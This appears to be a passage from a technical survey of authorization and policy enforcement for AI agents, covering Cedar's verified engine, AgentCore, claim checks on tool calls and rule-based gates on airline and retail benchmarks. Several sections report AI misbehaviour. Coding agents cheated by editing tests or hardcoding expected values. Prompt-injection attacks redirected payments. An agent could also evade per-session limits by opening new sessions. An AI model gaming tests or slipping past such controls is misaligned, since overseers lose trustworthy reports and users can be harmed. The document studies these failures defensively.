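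The test can also fail when only one rule matches. If the 26 MB video goes to an address the directory can't identify, only R4 matches. Without R4, no rule matches and the engine still denies the request, but by default. The verdict stays the same while the reason changes, so it is better to compare the determining rules than the verdicts alone. Deleting a restriction can also make the outcome stricter. The agenda for the supplier needs approval because of R2, but without R2 the engine would deny it.

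AgentCore runs a similar test on live traffic. A customer can put a new rule in log-only mode, where the engine evaluates it without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine then reports whether the rule matched a request and whether it would have changed the verdict. This tests the effect of adding a rule. A customer could test the effect of deleting an active rule by switching it to log-only mode, but the rule would not be enforced during the test.

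The engine tests each trial rule separately alongside the active rules, so its report can mislead about combinations of trial rules. Suppose a request is denied by default, and the customer is trying out one rule that permits it and another that forbids it. The engine reports that the first would change the verdict to allow. If the customer activates both, the second overrides the first and the verdict is still deny.

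### What engines report about their verdicts

Cedar, which calls each rule a policy, returns a list of *determining policies* with each verdict. For an allow, the list contains the permit rules that matched. For a denial by rule, it contains the forbid rules that matched, so the list for the confidential 26 MB file would contain both R1 and R4. For a default denial, the list is empty. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo tagged Private. One rule permits her any action on the photo, and another forbids anyone except the owner to view photos with that tag. Both rules match, so Cedar denies the request and lists only the forbid rule.

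To check a denial by rule, an auditor needs only this list, the text of the rule and the facts. An allow or a default denial also depends on rules that didn't match, so to check either, an auditor needs the larger set of rules that went into the evaluation, which AWS calls the considered policies.

Cedar has no "ask" verdict. The firm could get the same effect by adding a field for a person's approval and permitting email to outsiders only when the field is set. An email would then count as "ask" if Cedar denies it without approval and allows it with approval. In a similar AWS example for AgentCore, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour.

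One record from a working system is not enough on its own to replay the decision. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested a preview of the product with a $2,000 refund against a limit of $1,000. The record contains the decision (DENY), an empty list of determining policies and the reason, "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies". It also shows that the gateway was in log-only mode, which is why the refund went through anyway. However, the refund amount is in a separate log, and the record identifies the policy engine but not the version of its rules.

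An agent that receives only a default denial and an empty list has to guess which condition failed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a sample rule that permits refunds if the user is John and the amount is below $500. A $600 request from John and a $50 request from anyone else both end in a default denial with the same empty list. If the firm wrote the limit as a separate forbid rule, the record would identify that rule when a request broke it.

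Kube Agentic Networking, a project on agent traffic in Kubernetes clusters, proposes logging a default denial as an explicit entry named "default-deny". This would make the denial harder to overlook, but the entry still wouldn't show which condition failed.

Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, comes closer to a replayable record. Its decision log can include the input, the result, an identifier for the decision and the revision number of the bundle, which is the package that delivers rules and data to the engine. Operators can also set it to store the results of lookups that can change between runs, such as web requests. The record may still be incomplete, because the revision doesn't cover data that reaches the engine outside the bundle, and operators can mask sensitive fields, which may remove the value that decided the case.

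Open Policy Agent policies can return any structured value, so they can easily express "ask". However, the log does not automatically list the rules that determined a verdict. Policy authors who want that list must write each rule to return its own name.

### What the Cedar proofs establish

A correct record is little use if the engine itself has a bug. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how AWS addressed this by writing a second, much simpler version of the engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of this Lean model:

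- *Forbid trumps permit*: if a request satisfies any forbid rule, the verdict is deny.
- *Default deny*: if it satisfies no permit rule, the verdict is deny.
- *Explicit allow*: if the verdict is allow, the request satisfied some permit rule.
- *Order independence*: neither the order of the rules nor duplicates among them affect the verdict.
- *Sound slicing*: the engine's method of selecting the rules relevant to a request gives the same verdict as the full set.
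- *Validation soundness*: a rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.
- *Termination*: every function finishes.

The first property lets a checker accept a single forbid rule as sufficient evidence of a denial. Sound slicing helps with checking an allow, because the checker can leave out rules that could not have applied to the request. Validation soundness rules out many of the errors that would make Cedar skip a rule, but not arithmetic overflow errors, which aren't type errors.

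An engine that denied every request could satisfy all seven properties. (Default deny and explicit allow are the same statement in two forms, since there are only two verdicts.) The Lean model's definition of the decision rules out such an engine, because its few lines return allow exactly when at least one permit rule is satisfied and no forbid rule is. The same lines produce the list of determining policies, which none of the seven theorems covers. A reader has to read the definition and judge whether it is right, which is feasible because it is so short.

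These theorems are about a 1,673-line model written in Lean, not the 15,693 lines of Rust that customers run. To check that the two agree, the team runs both on millions of random policies and requests and compares the outputs. This testing, together with direct tests of the Rust code, found 21 bugs, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses. Work on the proofs found four more, all in the validator. The Lean model has no parser, so only tests check the step that turns a rule's text into the structure the engine evaluates. One of those tests, which prints a policy and reads it back, found six of the 21 bugs.

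An auditor can partly avoid this gap by replaying logged requests on the Lean model, which is a working program. The theorems would then apply directly to the program doing the replay, although the rule text would still have to pass through the unproved parser. In the team's tests, the model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

As AWS points out, trusting the proofs requires trusting only Lean's small proof-checking kernel. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several alternative checkers that accept the exported Cedar proofs, which reduces the reliance on that kernel. The exported file has 15.9 million lines, and the fastest checker takes about ten seconds.

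### Questions about every possible request

Replay concerns one request at a time. A firm may also want to know whether any request at all could get a confidential file to an outsider. Cedar can answer this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula for the email policy would be

confidential ∧ outside ∧ verdict ≠ deny.

Whenever the first two parts are true, R1 matches and the verdict is deny, so no values satisfy all three parts. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, and this answer holds for every file and every address.

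According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, the translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable. This means the analysis finds every violation, reports only violations that can happen, and always produces an answer. Cedar leaves out loops and other features of ordinary programming languages partly to make this possible.

In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) extends the Lean proofs to the analyses. In her example, a rule lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the rule denies everything. The solver finds a counterexample, but it contains a course category that is its own ancestor, which is impossible in real data. Another component repairs the counterexample to give a valid one, in which a user named Alice takes a course called Lean 101. Torlak proved the translation, the constraints on the data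 and this repair step correct, but the framework assumes without proof that the solver is correct.

Anyone can check a counterexample from the solver by running the request through the engine. But if the solver reports that no counterexample exists, there is no request to run, so the result depends on the solver being right.

Torlak modelled and proved five analyses from an AWS service in one working day. A tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in the policies for three of eight sample applications. Each query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. As with the engine, the service's production code is separate from the proved models, and its developers test it against them.

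AgentCore uses such analyses when a customer adds a rule, and AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that they check how the new rule interacts with all the existing ones. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an easily missed mistake. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exception, limiting it to orders above 200 items. The new version is longer and looks stricter, but it permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

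This protection doesn't extend to rules about earlier actions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's history conditions. A firm can replay the verdict on the third $2,000 transfer if it kept the events, but it can't use the solver to check whether some sequence of transfers would get past the cap. Such a search ought to find errors like the cap that counted responses instead of requests.

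### Proofs supplied by the party asking for permission

In all of these cases, the engine or someone auditing it does the proving. An older approach, which became known as proof-carrying authorization, gives that job to the requester. In 1999 Andrew Appel and Edward Felten proposed that whoever wants access should construct a proof that the policy permits it, and that the guard should only check the proof. They adapted this from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. The approach suits untrusted requesters because the guard can check a proof mechanically, even if finding it took ingenuity, and will reject an invalid one.

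For the salary sheet, the agent would submit the directory's signed statement that the recipient works at the firm, the file server's signed statement that the file is 2 MB, and the steps leading from these statements to "allow". The guard checks the signatures and the steps. Its check doesn't depend on whether a language model assembled the package or on what the model wrote about its motives.

Rules that must not match are again difficult, because a requester can leave out a document that would count against it. If the file server issued a "confidential" certificate only for confidential files, an agent could email a confidential file to a supplier by leaving out the certificate. The policy therefore has to require positive statements, such as a signed "not confidential", and a signed, complete list of the deny rules. Later versions of these logics added time limits, system state and single-use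 credentials.

AgentCore already uses part of this idea. The customer's tier in its discount rules comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, and the engine works out the verdict. Tallam goes further in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), where each request carries the chain of delegation behind it. If a person gives a planning agent the right to email anyone, and the planner passes on only the right to email colleagues, the next agent can email only colleagues, because its authority is the overlap of the two grants. Cryptography binds the permissions to the chain, so the last agent can't add one without detection.

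Tallam's design also makes later changes to the decision records detectable. In tests of the core engine, the limits on delegated authority held in every trial, and each decision took a few microseconds. This evidence is early, because Tallam argues for the design's main guarantees without formally proving them and hasn't yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark. Some of the paper's criticism of existing engines is also too broad. It describes them as stateless and limited to allow or deny, but Dogwood has since added state to Cedar, and Open Policy Agent can return more than two verdicts.

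Tamper evidence protects a record only after it is written, so it would not reveal that an engine had logged the wrong size for a file. A zero-knowledge proof could add privacy, because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A firm could commit to a policy and then prove to a regulator that a verdict followed from it, while keeping the rules and the file's details secret. The proof would still not show that the inputs were correct.

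### Errors that no proof catches

The most obvious of these is a false input, as with the acquisition plan that nobody had marked confidential. Arguments written by the model need particular care because some are instructions and others are claims. The amount in a refund request is an instruction: if the model writes $400, the tool pays $400, so a limit on the amount works as intended. The number of items in a discount request may instead be a claim about a customer's order. If the model wrote 60 for an order of 6, the request would satisfy the rule, and every theorem about Cedar would still hold. The caller's identity could also be false, and Cedar leaves it to the application to verify.

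The policy may also fail to express what its author wanted. AWS's sample refund rule is meant to allow "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so the engine denies a refund of exactly $500. Checks for contradictory or all-permitting rules would not flag this, since the rule is neither. If someone also wrote the requirement as a formula, a solver could check whether the rule was equivalent to it and would find the discrepancy. But the requirement exists only in English, so that person could get the formula wrong too.

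Finally, a proof about the engine doesn't cover actions that never reach it. AgentCore's rules apply only to tool calls routed through its gateway. Its history-based rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in a different AWS account or region, and they can't track a session if other software in the chain fails to pass on a token. Even when the rules cover a call, the caller can get around a limit on the number of calls, because it supplies the session's identifier and each new session starts counting from zero. An agent limited to ten emails per session could send ten more by opening another session, and replay would confirm that the engine decided each one correctly.

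## Tests with constructed cases: comparing a model's claims with server records

A policy engine can give a verdict without reading the model's explanation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, keep the explanation but put it in a format that software can check. With every tool call, the model fills in a form stating which tool it is using, on what, with what effect and under which rules. A server then compares each entry, or *action claim*, with facts it already holds. The form can also include a short prose summary, but the summary can't get an action allowed.

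Zhu and Wang ask the model only for statements about the action itself, which are true or false whatever the model's reasons were. They don't try to find out why it chose the action, because models often leave out what influenced them.

### The claims and the records

The example below follows a sample form in the paper, for an agent that wants to export some records.

| Entry | Model's claim | What the server compares it with |
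|---|---|---|
| Intent | Export | The intent certificate, a record of what the user asked for |
| Tool | `records.export` | The tool registry and the list of tools allowed for this request |
| Resource | `collection_a` | The call's arguments and the certificate |
| Effect | At most 50 records, sent to the user's downloads | The call's arguments and the certificate |
| Policy basis | The permissions needed and the rule that applies | The current policy |
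| Risk | High | The server's own rating of the tool |
| Untrusted sources | None | The server's record of outside content in the conversation |

The form also contains digests of the certificate, the policy and the call's arguments. A digest is a short value computed from content, and it changes if the content does. If the policy has changed since the model filled in the form, the digests differ and the server denies the call.

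Some entries can't be checked against server records. The records can show that a web page was in the conversation, but not whether an instruction on that page influenced the model. The form includes a question about this influence, and the server stores the model's answer without using it. The model also reports how uncertain it is. High uncertainty sends the call to a person, but low uncertainty doesn't make the call more likely to be allowed.

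### From comparisons to a verdict

The server makes 18 comparisons, and each has one of four results:

- *Match*: the claim agrees with the record.
- *Soft*: the claim has a weakness that doesn't contradict a critical fact. For example, the model rated the risk lower than the server does.
- *Unknown*: the claim or the server's record lacks the fact needed for the comparison.
- *Hard*: the claim or the action contradicts a critical fact, such as the tool, the target or the limit the user set.

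A match counts as allow, a soft or unknown result as review (the paper's name for ask), and a hard contradiction as deny. The strictest result becomes the outcome of the whole claim check, so one hard contradiction leads to deny even if there are 17 matches. High-risk tools get at least a review even if everything matches.

The server then combines this outcome with two others. Ordering the verdicts as allow < review < deny, the final verdict is

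d = max(d₀, d₁, d₂),

where d₀ is the outcome of ordinary authorization, d₁ that of the claim check, and d₂ that of any controls on the effect, such as a required preview before a deletion.

The final verdict is the strictest of the individual verdicts, so the model's claim can make it stricter but never more lenient. If ordinary authorization requires a review, a flawless form leaves the verdict at review. If ordinary authorization would allow the call but the form names the wrong recipient, the verdict becomes deny. An attacker who controlled the whole form could therefore block a permitted action but couldn't get a forbidden one approved. This follows from the rule itself, without an experiment, provided that ordinary authorization never reads the form. Zhu and Wang also ran their code on all 27 combinations of three verdicts, and it returned the strictest each time.

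For a numeric limit, the rule is

payload ≤ claim ≤ intent.

The payload is the amount in the call's arguments, and the intent is the limit in the certificate. Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 records, and reading records isn't a high-risk action.

| Payload | Claim | Intent | Result | Verdict if all else matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 100 | match | allow |
| 80 | 50 | 100 | hard: the call exceeds the claim | deny |
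| 40 | 150 | 100 | hard: the claim exceeds the request | deny |
| 150 | 150 | 100 | hard: the call and the claim exceed the request | deny |
| 40 | missing | 100 | unknown | review |
| 40 | 50 | unavailable | unknown | review |

In the third row, the action is harmless and only the model's description of it is wrong. The server denies the action in the fourth row even though the model's description is accurate.

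### Results on 136 scenarios

Zhu and Wang wrote eight basic tasks, including summarising records, creating an expense and deleting a record. Each task has one version in which the claim, the action and the records agree, four with soft defects and twelve with hard contradictions. This gives 136 scenarios, 96 of them with hard contradictions. They ran every scenario through the full check and three weaker ones.

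| Check | Hard contradictions allowed | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form justification: any text will do | 60 | 62.5% |
| Schema only: the form must be complete and well formed | 55 | 57.3% |
| Payload: tool, operation, resource and amounts must fit the call | 35 | 36.5% |
| Full profile: all comparisons | 0 | 0% |

The free-form check stopped 36 hard cases regardless of the text, because three of the eight tasks require review under any check and each has twelve hard cases. Requiring a well-formed claim stopped only five more, because a false claim can still be well formed. The payload check missed contradictions that involved the user's intent, the policy or the untrusted sources, because it did not cover those records.

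These shares don't measure how often dangerous actions get through, because Zhu and Wang chose the mix of cases and some of the contradictions are defects in the form alone. For example, a model that cites an invented rule produces a hard contradiction even if the user asked for exactly the action being checked.

The 0% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu and Wang took the expected verdicts from the same written profile that the code implements. This makes it the result of a *conformance test*, which checks whether a program follows its specification but can't show whether the specification is right. For example, the profile treats an understated risk as a soft defect, which leads to a verdict of review. Someone might reasonably think that a dangerous action should be denied if the model describes it as safe. Even if they were right, the test would still pass, because the code's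 verdict would match the expected one.

A second test connected the check to a reference version of a gateway built to *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents controlled access to applications. The gateway turns a proposed action into a draft for later approval. The free-form check passed all 48 hard cases on to drafting, the schema check 44, the payload check 28 and the full check none. The full check correctly let through all 16 soft cases and all 4 cases in which everything agreed.

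Every action in this test stopped at the draft. The design requires the server to look up all the facts again when a person approves a draft, because the policy or the records may have changed by then. Zhu and Wang didn't test that step.

### Altering a case and comparing verdicts

Conformance tests need an expected answer for every case. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this by running a program on two related inputs and checking how the outputs compare. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, defines such a relation as

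r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y)).

If two inputs are related in a certain way, the program's outputs for them must also be related in a certain way. For the email policy in the earlier examples, enlarging an attachment must never make the verdict less strict. A tester can check this by comparing the verdicts for two emails that differ only in attachment size, without knowing the correct verdict for either.

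Zhu and Wang ran 232 checks of this kind, and all passed. In 136 of them, the full check had to be at least as strict as the payload check on the same scenario. In the other 96, the verdict on a case with a hard contradiction had to be something other than allow and at least as strict as the verdict on the unaltered version. These 96 add no new evidence, because the full check had already denied all of those cases and no verdict is stricter than a denial, but they can catch mistakes in later versions of the code.

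A program that denied everything would pass all 232 checks. *Gimitest* notes that metamorphic relations in general are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

Some of the smaller checks on altered cases are more informative because they test ways of attacking the design. A malformed form normally leads to review, so an agent facing a denial might send one to get a review instead. Zhu and Wang tried this with all eight tasks under a policy that denied the action, and the verdict stayed at deny. They also damaged one part of a form and left a contradiction in another, and the server still found the contradiction.

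Testers can only catch a mistake if one of their cases triggers it. The hand-written cases missed the failure of Oathpost's coding-agent hook on very large integers, which Shaw then found with 1,360 automatically generated cases. To measure how sensitive the tests were, he also made 350 small changes to the source code of the two policy engines and the code they share. The tests missed 25% of the changed versions that loaded, although some of those changes may not have affected the program's behaviour. Zhu and Wang showed that their cases depend on whole groups of comparisons by switching those groups off, but they report no comparable test with small faults.

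### Forms filled in by models

In the tests so far, the researchers wrote the claims, but for a pilot study Zhu and Wang had four models fill in the form for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The server returned the expected verdict on the model's claim in 71 of 96 first attempts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B each succeeded on all 24, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 16 and Nemotron 3 Nano on 7. All eight of DeepSeek's misses happened because the hosting service failed.

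These figures don't measure how truthfully models describe their actions, because the prompt contained the server's facts and a model could succeed by copying them into the right places. A form without the required structure could also count as an agreement if it happened to get the expected verdict. Only two of Nemotron's forms had that structure, so at least five of its seven agreements came from forms that didn't.

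Feedback on errors didn't help overall. The researchers sent each model the errors the server reported and asked for another attempt, even when the first had succeeded. Eight attempts went from agreement to disagreement and three went the other way, so agreement fell from 71 to 66 of 96. When the models were given deliberately broken forms to repair, 19 of 32 repairs gave the expected verdict. However, none of the 64 first attempts and repairs that should have ended in a denial resulted in an allow verdict.

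Zhu and Wang later ran the saved claims through the current version of their code, which reduced the three results slightly, to 70 of 96, 65 of 96 and 17 of 32. They hadn't kept the models' full replies or the exact code and prompts of the original run, so nobody can reproduce that run.

Zhu and Wang also took 23 proposed calls from the banking part of *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated workplaces while attackers plant text to redirect them. The banking tasks include paying a bill, and one of the attackers' goals is to send as much money as possible to their own account. Eleven of the calls were legitimate, and the other twelve paired each of four user tasks with each of three attacks. Zhu and Wang did not run a model or a simulated bank.

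Every version of the check, even the free-form one, stopped all twelve attacks, because the banking tools involved are high-risk and always require review. The full check denied the attacks instead of sending them to review, and gave the reason that the proposal didn't belong to the user's task. This helps when reviewers are busy, because a reviewer who approves requests out of habit would never see these twelve.

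However, the researchers made the mismatch easy to find. They labelled each attack with the identifier of the attacker's task, while the certificate had the identifier of the user's task, so the server only had to check whether the two matched. A fraudulent payment in a real system would not have such a label. The server would have to detect it from the recipient or the amount, which this test didn't cover.

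### What a claim adds to the server's own facts

If payload ≤ claim and claim ≤ intent, then payload ≤ intent. The server holds both the payload and the intent, so it could compare them directly, without a claim from the model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The host program takes the facts it needs from its own records, so a model's assertion that a customer has approved something can't satisfy a rule.

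Checking the model's claim can therefore detect additional errors only when the action is within the user's limits but differs from the claim. In the second row of the table of limits, the call would read 80 records when the user permits 100, but the model's claim was at most 50. This mismatch might reveal a mistake in the call's arguments. However, the check also blocks or delays a correct call if the model fills in the form badly. Zhu and Wang didn't measure how often either happens with working agents.

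In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from coding agents that made real changes in a sandbox. Before each shell command, the model had to choose a type, such as "collect-info" for a command that only reads, and write a reason in its own words. The harness then compared the files before and after the command, and recorded a contradiction if a command declared as read-only had changed a file.

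They gave two models 206 programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so that a model can pass only by cheating. In 49 of 400 completed runs, the model cheated, either by editing the tests or by tailoring its code to them. The type check contradicted the model in only 3 of these 49 runs. Two people read the written reasons and found that the model had openly described the cheating in 44 of the 49, including those 3. One reason included the phrase "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

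The type check did so badly partly because the models mostly changed code through editing tools. The harness itself assigned the type for those tools, so the check had no claim from the model to contradict. In this experiment, the models' written reasons were far more useful for detecting misconduct than the typed field, but the models had no particular incentive to hide what they were doing. A model trying to deceive a reviewer might write more careful reasons. Zhu and Wang are right not to grant permission based on prose, since an attacker may have influenced it. But to avoid storing private data, their audit record omits the free-text summaries, which an investigator might need.

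A model's claim can also correctly name the object to be changed when the user did not authorize the change. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the planning model no tools. For each step, the planner writes a short contract with a goal and an exact quotation from the user, and a smaller, trusted model decides what the user authorized and writes the tool call. Across 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage, the contracts named all 56 objects that were later changed. Yet 10 of the 96 runs included an unauthorized action, the same number as when a reviewer saw only the planner's command, with no statement of intent.

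The errors came from ambiguous requests. If a user asks to cancel "my stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, the planner has to work out which jobs those are. Sometimes it listed the wrong jobs in the contract, and the trusted model had no access to the job system, so it couldn't check. An auditor could find these mistakes afterwards by comparing the contracts with the request, but the contracts did not prevent them.

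In the form-based design, the intent certificate is supposed to settle such questions, so it matters a great deal who writes it. The earlier paper that introduced these certificates, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), lets either fixed rules or a model write them from the user's message. Three models correctly identified the general kind of request in 73% to 85% of 55 tasks, but the limits on resources in only 18% to 58%.

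They then ran 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests through the whole system. The gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for but executed none of them. In 24 of the 40, the agent had increased an amount and the certificate had a weak limit or none. According to a later analysis of the same trials, stricter handling of the certificates would have rejected all 40 drafts, but would also have cut the share of legitimate tasks that produced a usable result from 33% to 14%.

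The later design sends a call to review if a limit it needs is unavailable, but it treats a wrong limit like any other fact. If the user asked for 100 records and a model wrote 1,000 in the certificate, a call for 900 with an accurate claim of 900 would match. A certificate written by a model is therefore not fully authoritative, even if it is stored on the server and a different model proposed the action.

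### An independent test

The tests show that the code followed its written rules on the cases tried, including some with combinations of missing, malformed and contradictory entries. They also show that some models can fill in the form when given the facts. They don't show whether the design makes a working agent safer, because no action in these tests had a real effect.

Nobody outside the project can repeat the tests, because Zhu and Wang have not published the code or the task-level data. They also disclose a possible competing interest, since both are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains OpenPort, and the claim check is designed to work with OpenPort. This affiliation makes an outside test more valuable, but it is no reason to doubt the reported counts.

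Such a test would need correct answers from someone other than the designers. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how to get them in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a single operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. A refund, for example, may be lawful while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. A checker that always denies gets half the contexts wrong, whereas it would score well on the 232 checks. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. Two existing policy engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, provided the answers for another 1,594 requests.

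The test would also need to execute the allowed actions and inspect the results. Jing and colleagues ran them in a local environment, then read back account balances, database rows and files. They counted unusable answers separately from denials. When Qwen3.5-9B had to give a structured review, it let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of these were blocked only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. The same setting completed 10 of 80 lawful requests. Forcing the output into a valid format raised that to 71, still with no forbidden action. The claim check sends malformed forms and service failures to review along with real doubts, so its test needs to count these separately too.

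Tests should examine lawful requests as carefully as attacks, because taking the strictest outcome can block them. On 1,215 requests from the policy engines' examples, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model's approval as well removed that error but blocked 171 lawful requests. Zhu and Wang's main test had only eight scenarios in which everything agreed, far too few to estimate how often lawful requests would be blocked. To measure this, an outside team would have to let models write their own claims for many ordinary requests, without the server's facts in the prompt, and count how often a mistake in the form stopped work that the user had authorized.

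## Trials of rule-based gates and how much written policy they cover

In 2026 several teams tested rule-based gates on working agents, using the customer-service benchmark from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025). The gates stopped most violations that their rules described. But each rule set covered only part of its policy, and the gates relied on some facts that came from the customer.

### A booking system that doesn't enforce its own policy

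In the benchmark, a second model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent gets the company's policy as ordinary text, along with tools that look up records and tools that change them. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, each task requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the right changes, and the scoring checks the final state of the database.

The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document contains two warnings about this. A violation therefore raises no error, and the agent tells the customer that the request succeeded. In the paper's test, an agent running on Qwen3-235B made at least one change outside the intended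 solution in 54 of 100 conversations.

The shop's tools are stricter. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error and changes nothing.

### Four hand-written checks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures were silent. The database ended up wrong, but no tool had returned an error. They then wrote four small programs that read the database before a change goes through:

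- The cancellation check denies a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown make the reservation eligible.
- The passenger check denies any change to the number of passengers.
- The baggage check denies removing bags or charging the wrong price for them.
- The read-first check denies a change to a record that the agent hasn't looked up in the current session.

The agent gets the reason for any denial, but if one of the programs crashes, the call goes ahead.

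GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of 250 runs without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition gave 30.8% and 43.1%, so the gain was unlikely to be luck. The share of tasks the model solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. The checks denied at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

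The four programs varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check denied 161 calls, none of which were in the benchmark's intended solutions. The baggage check denied 42 calls, but the intended solutions needed 40 of them. Rerunning the baggage check would reproduce these errors along with its correct verdicts.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost the whole gain, but their removal test only weakly supports this. Removing that check from a set of five lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. They also used the same tasks to write the checks and to test them, and didn't try stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt.

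Blocking a bad call doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. In one task, the agent kept running into the same denial and failed all five attempts. But recovery seems to be more common. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested another rule-based gate, and 52 of the 68 airline runs with a denied call still succeeded, as did 108 of 131 retail runs.

The checks add little where the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks on, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected retries.

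### Turning policy text into rules

Writing such checks by hand takes an engineer's time for every policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that drafts them from the policy document:

1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. A model rewrites each clause as "block when [condition]", choosing the condition from a fixed list. It goes through the policy five times.
3. Software repairs or rejects defective rules, then keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
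4. The surviving rules go into a file, each with the policy sentence it came from.

After that, no model takes part in the verdicts, but a person still has to prepare the list of conditions (34 for the three companies) and the code that evaluates each one. The compiler can't enforce a clause whose condition nobody anticipated.

A rule is either a *forbidden* rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds (for example, the ticket is basic economy), or a *precondition*, which blocks a call until its condition holds (for example, the customer has agreed to the change). A precondition that requires confirmation is similar to an ask verdict, except that the agent itself has to ask the customer.

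The third step was necessary. The model turned a sentence about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no retail conversation could have got past that point. Another rule would have required the customer's approval to check a flight's status. Defects of this sort affected 29 of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so drafting with a better model doesn't remove the need for checking.

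These checks compare names and tool descriptions. Unlike the proofs about Cedar, they don't establish how the rules behave together, and they don't show whether a rule matches the policy sentence it came from. The phone company's policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. The new rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded.

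A subtler mistake remained in the compiled rules. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic-economy flights but lets them change cabin on those flights. The compiled rule blocks both. The researchers' hand-written rules for measuring violations contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found it only when they went through individual refusals.

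### One denied cancellation, fact by fact

In task 48 of the airline set, the customer wants to cancel and says the booking was made that morning. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for another policy-enforcement system, reports that the reservation record shows the booking is 13 days old. Yu and colleagues print the rule that applies, AIR-AUTO-FBD-04, which blocks a cancellation unless one of four grounds holds. Two other rules restrict the cancellation tool. The code that evaluates the conditions is not public, so the sources below are inferred from the policy and how the gate collects facts.

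| Condition | Fact needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ground 1: booked in the last 24 hours | Booking time | Reservation record |
| Ground 2: the airline cancelled the flight | Flight status | Flight record |
| Ground 3: business class | Cabin | Reservation record |
| Ground 4: insurance covers the reason | Insurance bought | Reservation record |
| | Reason for cancelling | Customer's message |
| Also required: no part of the trip flown | Flight dates and status | Flight record |
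| Also required: customer has confirmed | A "yes" to this action | Customer's message |

The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate copies the booking time from the tool's reply. The agent then calls the cancellation tool with only the reservation number. The booking is too old and no other ground for cancellation applies, so the gate denies the call and returns the rule's identifier with the policy sentence.

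The gate takes facts only from the fields of tool results and from the customer's messages, so its decision doesn't depend on the agent, which may well have accepted the customer's claim and may have written "booked today" in its notes. For the same reason, an attacker's hidden text can't get a call allowed just by making the model write that the user approved it.

Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check also relies on the record. With it, the agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without it.

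Their check reads the database directly, whereas the compiled gate has only what the agent's tools have returned. If the agent tried to cancel a reservation without looking it up, the gate would not have the booking time. According to Yu and colleagues, a rule that forbids a call lets it through when a fact the rule needs is missing, much as Cedar skips a rule that produces an error. A read-first check like Reddy's would prevent this.

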